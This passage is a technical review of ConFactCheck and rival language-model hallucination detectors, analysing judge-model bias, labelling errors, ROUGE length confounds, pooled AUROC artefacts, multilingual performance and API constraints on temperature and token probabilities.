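GPT-4.1-mini could use its own knowledge of the world when judging whether two facts match. Suppose the original text and the regenerated answer both say that the Eisenhower Executive Office Building was built in 1952. The judge should give them a 0 because they match, but it might give them a 1 if it compares them with the real dates instead of with each other.

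Letting the judge use its own knowledge would catch an error that appears in both answers, but the method would no longer be a consistency check. The verdict would depend on what the judge has learned, and a judge that had learned something false would flag facts that both answers stated correctly. The detector's test scores would also be harder to interpret, because nobody could tell how much came from asking again and how much from the judge's memory.

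Leaving out the question keeps the judge from assessing whether the answers are true, since a judge given only "1952" and "1952" has no information about what the year refers to. Including the question makes the comparison more accurate, but the judge's view of what is true can then interfere with it. To address this, Matta and colleagues show their judge the question but tell it not to work out or verify the answer itself.

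The encoder from Hoche and colleagues was trained on answers marked right or wrong, but it still groups identical hallucinations together, as a matching step should, instead of judging whether they are true.

Labelling test data against reference answers is also a form of matching, so the same mistakes about dates and names can occur there.

### Lenient judges and related models

Judge models can be too generous in other tasks as well. The first one that Roy Dipta and colleagues used rated almost every question as highly relevant. ConFactCheck's judge must output 0 or 1, so its ratings can't cluster near the top of a scale, but its instructions already favour a match.

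Prompt wording can matter too, as *CREDENCE* found for prompts that split text into claims. Gupta and colleagues report results for only one matching prompt, so it isn't clear how much their scores depend on its wording.

A judge may also favour text from its own family of models. This matters less for matching than for rating quality, because the judge isn't choosing between two authors. The problem didn't arise in the main experiments, where an OpenAI model judged answers from Llama and Qwen. The risk is greater if the judge also assesses whether the facts are true, because related models can get the same facts wrong, as the overlap between Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet in *HalluScore* suggests.

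In their main experiments, Matta and colleagues used one Qwen model both to answer questions and to group the answers. They then tested nine other models with the same judge to check that judge bias didn't explain the results. This is a reasonable test of whether the judge favours its own answers, but it can't reveal errors that affect every model's answers equally, such as grouping vague answers with precise ones. Detecting those would require a second judge.

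### Making the comparison more reliable

The most direct improvement is to give the judge the question along with each pair and ask whether the new answer supports the original fact, contradicts it or leaves it unclear.

| Question | Original fact | Regenerated fact | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did BSkyB launch its digital service? | 1998 | 1 October 1998 | supports |
| When did BSkyB launch its digital service? | 1 October 1998 | 1998 | unclear |
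| When did Argentina win the FIFA World Cup? | 2022 | 1978, 1986 and 2022 | supports |
| Who was US president in 1991? | George W. Bush | George Bush | contradicts |
| When did construction of the building take place? | 1952 | I don't know | unclear |

The third row is the false alarm from the paper's appendix. Asking the judge whether the answer supports the fact, instead of whether the two are the same, would remove it. Gupta and colleagues didn't test such a prompt, so its effect on their scores is unknown.

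An "unclear" verdict is only useful if the program acts on it. The program could ask a narrower question, such as which day BSkyB launched the service, or look the fact up. If it needs a number straight away, it could count the pair as 0.5, as SelfCheckGPT does with answers that are neither yes nor no.

Each extra judge adds only one call per text. On NQ Open, two more judges would raise the average from 3.8 calls to 5.8. If three judges each get 10% of pairs wrong, independently of one another, a majority vote gets only 2.8% wrong. The share of ten-fact texts with at least one judging mistake would fall from 65% to 25%.

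But judges given the same incomplete prompt won't make independent mistakes. If all three judges get the same 6% of pairs wrong because those pairs can't be decided without the question, and their other mistakes are independent, the vote still gets about 6.5% wrong. Adding the question to the prompt should therefore come before adding judges.

Anyone relying on the detector should also check some of its verdicts by hand, on the kind of text they use. If the error rate is around 10%, about 140 independent pairs are enough to estimate it to within five percentage points. The person checking should see the question and the original sentence, and count false matches and false mismatches separately. False matches take more effort to find because they are among the facts the detector accepted, so a user who checks only the flagged facts will miss them.

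## What do the published detection scores show?

A detector can be wrong because the model repeats an error, the question is vague, or the answers are matched carelessly. Tests on answers labelled right or wrong measure the combined effect of all three, because they compare the detector's final scores with those labels. The results also depend on how accurate the labels are and how the researchers ran the competing detectors.

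### ConFactCheck and its rivals

Gupta and colleagues tested ConFactCheck on three sets of questions and on the WikiBio biographies. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answered the questions at temperature 1 and then regenerated the facts in their own answers. GPT-3 had already written the biographies, so the two models only checked them.

The comparison included HaDes, INSIDE, the question-rewording part of SAC3 and two variants of SelfCheckGPT. One SelfCheckGPT variant uses a judge model, and the other writes multiple-choice questions and answers them from each sample. HaDes uses features such as a word's part of speech and average probability to predict whether the word is hallucinated. INSIDE measures how widely ten sampled answers spread in the model's internal representations. HaDes, SAC3 and INSIDE need a question as input, so they couldn't run on the biographies. The table shows the AUC-PR.

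| Dataset and model | ConFactCheck | SelfCheckGPT, judge | SelfCheckGPT, multiple choice | SAC3, rewording only | INSIDE | HaDes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Open, Llama 3.1 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| NQ Open, Qwen2.5 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| HotpotQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
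| WebQA, Llama 3.1 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| WebQA, Qwen2.5 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| WikiBio, Llama 3.1 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.83 | – | – | – |
| WikiBio, Qwen2.5 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | – | – | – |

ConFactCheck beat every other method on WebQA with both models and on HotpotQA with Qwen. It tied with SelfCheckGPT's judge variant on NQ Open with Qwen and trailed it in the other four comparisons, including both on the biographies. Both methods average 0.785 over the eight comparisons. In their abstract, Gupta and colleagues claim higher accuracy than existing methods, but their conclusion that ConFactCheck performs "on par with other approaches" fits these numbers better.

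The ConFactCheck scores come from beam decoding, which Gupta and colleagues chose because it gave the best results. With greedy decoding, ConFactCheck would lead SelfCheckGPT's judge variant only on WebQA with Llama (0.62 against 0.54), tie on HotpotQA with Qwen, and trail in the other six comparisons. Two of its three wins therefore depend on beam decoding, which takes more computation than greedy decoding.

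The two methods also seem to have used different judges. ConFactCheck sent its pairs of facts to GPT-4.1-mini, while Gupta and colleagues describe running SelfCheckGPT's judge variant with Llama and Qwen. Manakul and colleagues had found that weaker models, including an early Llama, couldn't make this kind of comparison reliably. A stronger judge might have raised SelfCheckGPT's scores, so a fair test would use the same judge for both methods.

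### Calls and running times

Gupta and colleagues measured the average time each method took per question on NQ Open.

| Detector | Calls or samples | Llama 3.1 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| INSIDE | 10 | 4.9 s | 5.7 s |
| ConFactCheck | 3.8 | 9.5 s | 9.0 s |
| SelfCheckGPT, judge | 20 | 13.4 s | 12.2 s |
| SAC3, rewording only | 5 | 15.5 s | 29.4 s |
| SelfCheckGPT, multiple choice | 20 | 58.9 s | 47.9 s |

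INSIDE was the fastest method, but it scored lower than ConFactCheck on every set of questions. It also needs access to the model's activations, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

ConFactCheck made about one call for every five samples SelfCheckGPT took, but with Llama it was only 1.4 times as fast. ConFactCheck also spends time on tagging, generating questions and sending facts to the judge over the network. SelfCheckGPT's 20 samples don't include its judge's calls to compare each sample with each sentence, so a user who pays per call might save more money than time by using ConFactCheck.

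Much of ConFactCheck's speed advantage disappears when SelfCheckGPT uses fewer samples. On WebQA with Llama, SelfCheckGPT's judge variant took 14.1 seconds with 20 samples and 8.4 seconds with five, and scored 0.54 both times. ConFactCheck took 8.8 seconds and was clearly more accurate, scoring 0.66, but its lead was largest on WebQA with Llama. Gupta and colleagues didn't report a five-sample test on NQ Open or HotpotQA, where SelfCheckGPT had done better with Llama.

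### What guessing would score

Scores from different rows of the main table aren't comparable, because the score for random guessing rises with the share of hallucinated answers. On NQ Open, ConFactCheck scores 0.80 for Qwen and 0.73 for Llama. Qwen's score could be higher because its errors are easier to detect, or just because it makes more of them.

The main table doesn't give these shares for the three sets of questions, but Gupta and colleagues report them for a separate test with Microsoft's Phi-3 models. The table shows ConFactCheck's AUC-PR, with the score for guessing in brackets.

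| Size of Phi-3 model | NQ Open | HotpotQA | WebQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.69 (0.65) | 0.74 (0.69) | 0.63 (0.49) |
| 7 billion | 0.73 (0.58) | 0.74 (0.60) | 0.62 (0.46) |
| 13 billion | 0.71 (0.54) | 0.76 (0.64) | 0.65 (0.50) |

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ConFactCheck works about equally well for all three model sizes. The raw scores support this, but the margins over guessing are lowest for the smallest model on two of the three datasets. On NQ Open, the margin is 0.04 for the smallest model and 0.15 and 0.17 for the larger ones. On HotpotQA, it is 0.05 for the smallest and 0.14 and 0.12 for the others. The smallest model's errors were therefore the hardest to find on these two datasets. This is surprising because Tan and colleagues found that larger models repeat a greater share of their errors, which should make those errors harder to find. Three sizes from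 one model family are too few to establish how size affects detection.

Readers can only estimate what guessing would score in the main table. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a critique of how researchers test hallucination detectors, includes results for Llama 3.1 8B on NQ Open. The model answered wrongly or refused 57% of the time with a plain prompt, and 71% when the prompt included five sample questions and answers. ConFactCheck's 0.73 would be 0.16 above guessing if the first figure applied to Gupta and colleagues' test, but only 0.02 above if the second did.

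The plain prompt is probably closer to what they used, but their answers were generated at temperature 1 and the critique's at 0.1. A higher temperature usually produces more errors, which would raise the score for guessing. By either estimate, HaDes's score of 0.54 for the same model is worse than guessing.

Manakul and colleagues published WikiBio's labels, so the score for guessing doesn't have to be estimated. Guessing scores 0.73. ConFactCheck beats that by 0.13 with Llama and 0.12 with Qwen, while SelfCheckGPT's judge variant beats it by 0.19 and 0.17. ConFactCheck's scores are slightly below the 0.875 that Manakul and colleagues got using token probabilities from GPT-3, the model that wrote the biographies. A user may not have access to those probabilities.

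### Labels from a language model

People labelled the sentences in WikiBio. For the three sets of questions, a language model labelled each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the dataset's reference answer. Gupta and colleagues name GPT-4.1-mini as the labelling model in their main text but GPT-4o in the appendix that describes a check of the labels. In that check, two people labelled 150 answers from each dataset.

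| Dataset | Model agrees with first person | Model agrees with second person | The two people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ Open | 84% | 82.6% | 96% |
| HotpotQA | 93% | 91% | 91% |
| WebQA | 89% | 84% | 88% |

On HotpotQA and WebQA, the model agreed with the people about as often as they agreed with each other, so the disagreements may come from answers that are hard to classify. The disagreements on NQ Open are more worrying because the people nearly always agreed with each other there, but the model differed from each of them on about one answer in six.

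Errors of that size would make even a perfect detector look flawed. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are wrong, and the labelling model marks eight of those as right and eight of the other 40 as wrong. A detector that flagged exactly the 60 wrong answers would match only 52 of the 60 "wrong" labels. It would score 87% on both precision and recall, and its AUROC would be 0.83 instead of 1.

Random labelling errors tend to lower all detectors' scores and shrink the differences between them. They make a gap of 0.03, such as SelfCheckGPT's lead on NQ Open with Llama, harder to interpret, though they don't explain why one method beats another.

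Errors that the labelling model shares with the detector are more serious because they can raise the detector's score. According to the main text, GPT-4.1-mini both labelled the answers and judged ConFactCheck's pairs of facts. Suppose a model answers that the Titanic sank on 14 April 1912, but the reference answer and the regenerated fact both give 15 April. If GPT-4.1-mini overlooks the one-day difference, it labels the original answer right and also judges that the two facts match, so accepting the wrong date counts as a correct decision by the detector.

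One person checked the judge's fact-matching verdicts separately from the labelling, so that audit can't show how often this happens. Relabelling the answers by hand or with a different model would show whether ConFactCheck still leads on WebQA. WikiBio is the only dataset with human labels, and the only one where ConFactCheck trails SelfCheckGPT with both models. The labels may not be the reason, though, because the biographies are much longer than the answers to questions.

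### A right answer with a wrong date

Even an accurate label can measure something different from what the detector measures. ConFactCheck correctly flagged the date 1952 in the answer about the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, but the test counted this as a mistake because the answer named the right building and was therefore labeled "correct".

Suppose the tagger marks two key facts in the sentence about the building's history, "1952" and "President Dwight D. Eisenhower", and ConFactCheck flags only the year. That sentence scores 1/2. If the other sentence, which names the building, has no flags, it scores 0, and the average for the whole answer is 0.25. The answer is labelled "correct", but the detector ranks it as more suspicious than any answer without flags. This lowers the AUC-PR if some of those unflagged answers are labelled wrong.

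A true answer can also be labeled "wrong". An answer that said only that the Treasury Building is next to the White House, for example, would get that label because it doesn't answer the question. A detector that found nothing false in it would be scored as having missed a hallucination.

Labels for individual facts would solve both problems. Sawczyn and colleagues used such labels for their biographies, and a question-answering set with similar labels would measure whether ConFactCheck finds the false part of an answer. The published scores measure only whether the method can rank wrong answers to trivia questions above right ones.

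### Word overlap and the length of an answer

Many other detectors have scores based on much cruder labels. ROUGE, a family of measures that researchers designed for summaries, compares the words in an answer with those in a reference answer. One version, ROUGE-L, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. A common rule labels an answer a hallucination if this score is below 0.3:

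ROUGE-L = 2 × words in the shared sequence ÷ (words in the answer + words in the reference)

In an example from *The Illusion of Progress*, a model is asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. It replies, "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813", and the reference answer is "1813". The reply has 12 words, the reference has one, and they share one word, so the score is 2 ÷ 13, or 0.15, and the correct reply gets the label "hallucination". In another example, about the number of episodes in a television season, the wrong reply "23 episodes" passes because it scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes".

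The study replaced these labels with judgments from GPT-4o-mini and retested several detectors on answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The table shows the detectors' AUROC on Mistral's answers to NQ Open questions with a plain prompt.

| Detector | ROUGE labels | Labels from GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| EigenScore, the measure INSIDE uses | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.84 | 0.73 |
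| Length of the answer | 0.93 | 0.63 |

The score for perplexity, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to its own words, fell the most among the established detectors, by 31%. The study reports 45.9% because it divides the fall by the new score instead of the original. The effect was smaller for Llama, and the semantic entropy score for its answers to trivia questions rose from 0.77 to 0.83 with the new labels.

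Answer length explains much of the problem, as the last row shows. ROUGE marks long answers as wrong because their extra words don't appear in the short reference, so counting words predicts its labels very well. A detector can therefore score well by responding to length. EigenScore's correlation with answer length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. Repeating the sentences in Mistral's answers four times raised a detector's AUROC on NQ Open under ROUGE from 0.85 to 0.96, although it added no information.

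Answer length remained a useful signal even when the labels were better. When the prompt included five example answers, the average length of ten sampled answers had a mean AUROC of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. Wrong answers tended to be longer, perhaps because a model that makes one mistake then elaborates on it.

People also reviewed 200 answers, and ROUGE and GPT-4o-mini had disagreed on most of them. GPT-4o-mini matched the reviewers' judgments on 72% of the answers and ROUGE on 14%. This suggests GPT-4o-mini is more reliable when the two disagree, but both would be right more often on ordinary answers.

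Gupta and colleagues avoided the ROUGE problem by using a language model for their labels. But they didn't compare ConFactCheck with answer length, which takes almost no computation to measure. In *The Illusion of Progress*, length alone had an AUC-PR of 0.68 for Llama 3.1 8B on NQ Open with a plain prompt, and semantic entropy had 0.70. ConFactCheck scored only slightly higher, at 0.73, for the same model and dataset. The two studies used different temperatures and labelling models, so the small gap doesn't prove that ConFactCheck adds little, but it is a reason to include length in the next comparison.

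### How pooling can change a ranking

The choice of data can matter as much as the labels. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six detectors on four small models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each model answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, for a total of 600 answers. Self-evaluation, in which the model rates its confidence in each of its claims from 1 to 10, performed best overall. Self-consistency, which compares the claims in five samples, came second. The table shows their AUROC.

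| Dataset | Share of answers that were wrong | Self-evaluation | Self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 2.5% | 0.72 | 0.93 |
| Natural Questions | 74% | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 93% | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| All answers together | 57% | 0.69 | 0.64 |

Self-consistency did better on two of the three datasets but came second when Cherif pooled the answers. The pooled score also rewards a detector for giving higher scores to all the answers from a dataset where most are wrong. A program that ranked answers only by dataset, with TruthfulQA as most suspicious and ARC-Challenge as least, would have a pooled AUROC of about 0.91. That is far above the best real detector's, even though the program could not tell right answers from wrong ones within a dataset.

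The scores for single datasets have problems too. Only five of the 200 answers on ARC-Challenge were wrong, and all five came from one model, so self-consistency's score of 0.93 there is weak evidence of how well it detects other errors.

Cherif also reports that semantic entropy, a judge model and a retrieval-based check gave higher suspicion scores to right answers than to wrong ones. For semantic entropy, the suggested reason is that small models repeat common misconceptions but phrase correct answers in many ways. After Cherif reversed the three detectors' scores, their pooled AUROCs were 0.53, 0.51 and 0.45. They must have been 0.47, 0.49 and 0.55 before, all close to guessing, so the reversal made the retrieval-based check worse.

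This result is weak evidence against looking facts up, because it shows only that this implementation failed on small models' answers. The retrieval-based check gave nearly every answer a suspicion score of about 0.94, which suggests that it rarely found support, even for correct answers.

### Other languages

Gupta and colleagues tested ConFactCheck only in English. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues, 2026) tested three other detectors in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu, using four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows averages over the four models for questions about the capitals of countries, counties and other regions.

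| | English | German | Hindi | Bengali | Urdu |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 77% | 64% | 32% | 28% | 26% |
| AUROC, SelfCheckGPT (word counts) | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| AUROC, semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| AUROC, classifier on activations | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.70 |

Datta and colleagues conclude that detection falls much less than accuracy. The comparison slightly favors the detectors, because accuracy can fall to zero while guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Semantic entropy's advantage over guessing fell from 0.21 in English to 0.09 in Urdu, a loss of 57%, which is close to the 66% fall in accuracy. SelfCheckGPT kept more of its advantage. Semantic entropy's score fell less on questions about which country a place is in, from 0.77 in English to 0.70 in Urdu.

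These results are mildly encouraging for consistency checks, but ConFactCheck has more steps that can fail. It needs a tagger and a question generator for each language, and its judge has to recognise different spellings of a name. Datta and colleagues labelled an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. In the languages other than English, this rule often rejected correct answers because the model had spelled a name differently. ConFactCheck's judge could make the same mistake when it compares answers.

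Translating a text into English before checking it would avoid needing new tools, but translation can change the names that ConFactCheck tests. When Datta and colleagues compared translation systems for their dataset, some turned the company name "Future Shop" into the Hindi for "shop of the future".

### Temperature and probabilities in commercial systems

ConFactCheck needs a model that can answer at low temperature and report its token probabilities. Small open models allow both, but many commercial models are more restrictive. OpenAI's API reference lists token log-probabilities as an optional output, but some models may not provide them.

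OpenAI's recent models usually write out some reasoning before they answer, and this affects which settings users can change. The OpenAI developer forum thread *Temperature in GPT-5 models* includes a GPT-5 nano error message that rejects a temperature of 0.1 and allows only the default of 1. In *feat(openai/azure): enable temperature when reasoning_effort=none for…*, a proposed code change for software that connects to these models, henry-fung says users can set the temperature for GPT-5.1, 5.2 and 5.4 only if they turn reasoning off.

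Some newer models may not let users turn reasoning off. EvoLink, a company that resells access to AI models, lists GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol as examples. If OpenAI has kept the earlier rule, users can't lower the temperature of these two models at all. Other developers set their own rules, which can change with each release, so it is safer to test the exact model before building a detector around it.

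At a fixed temperature of 1, the regenerated fact is sampled at random, so it may not be the model's most likely answer. If the model gives a correct answer with probability 0.9, a single new answer will wrongly contradict it one time in ten. The user could ask several times and take the most common answer, but ConFactCheck would then lose much of its advantage of needing fewer calls.

Without token probabilities, ConFactCheck also cannot run its confidence test. With Llama, matching alone scored 0.10 below SelfCheckGPT's judge variant on NQ Open, 0.07 below it on HotpotQA and 0.02 above it on WebQA. With Qwen, the two methods scored within 0.01 of each other on all three datasets. For a model that provides only text, SelfCheckGPT therefore has the better published scores overall, at least when the original answers are as short as these.

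Gupta and colleagues suggest having an open model answer the questions, which would restore both the low temperature and the probabilities. In 2023, Manakul and colleagues tried a related substitution, using an open Llama model's probabilities to assess text from GPT-3, and it worked noticeably worse than using GPT-3's own. Their test used the probabilities Llama assigned to GPT-3's wording, whereas ConFactCheck would use the open model's confidence in its own short answers, so the drop in performance might be smaller.
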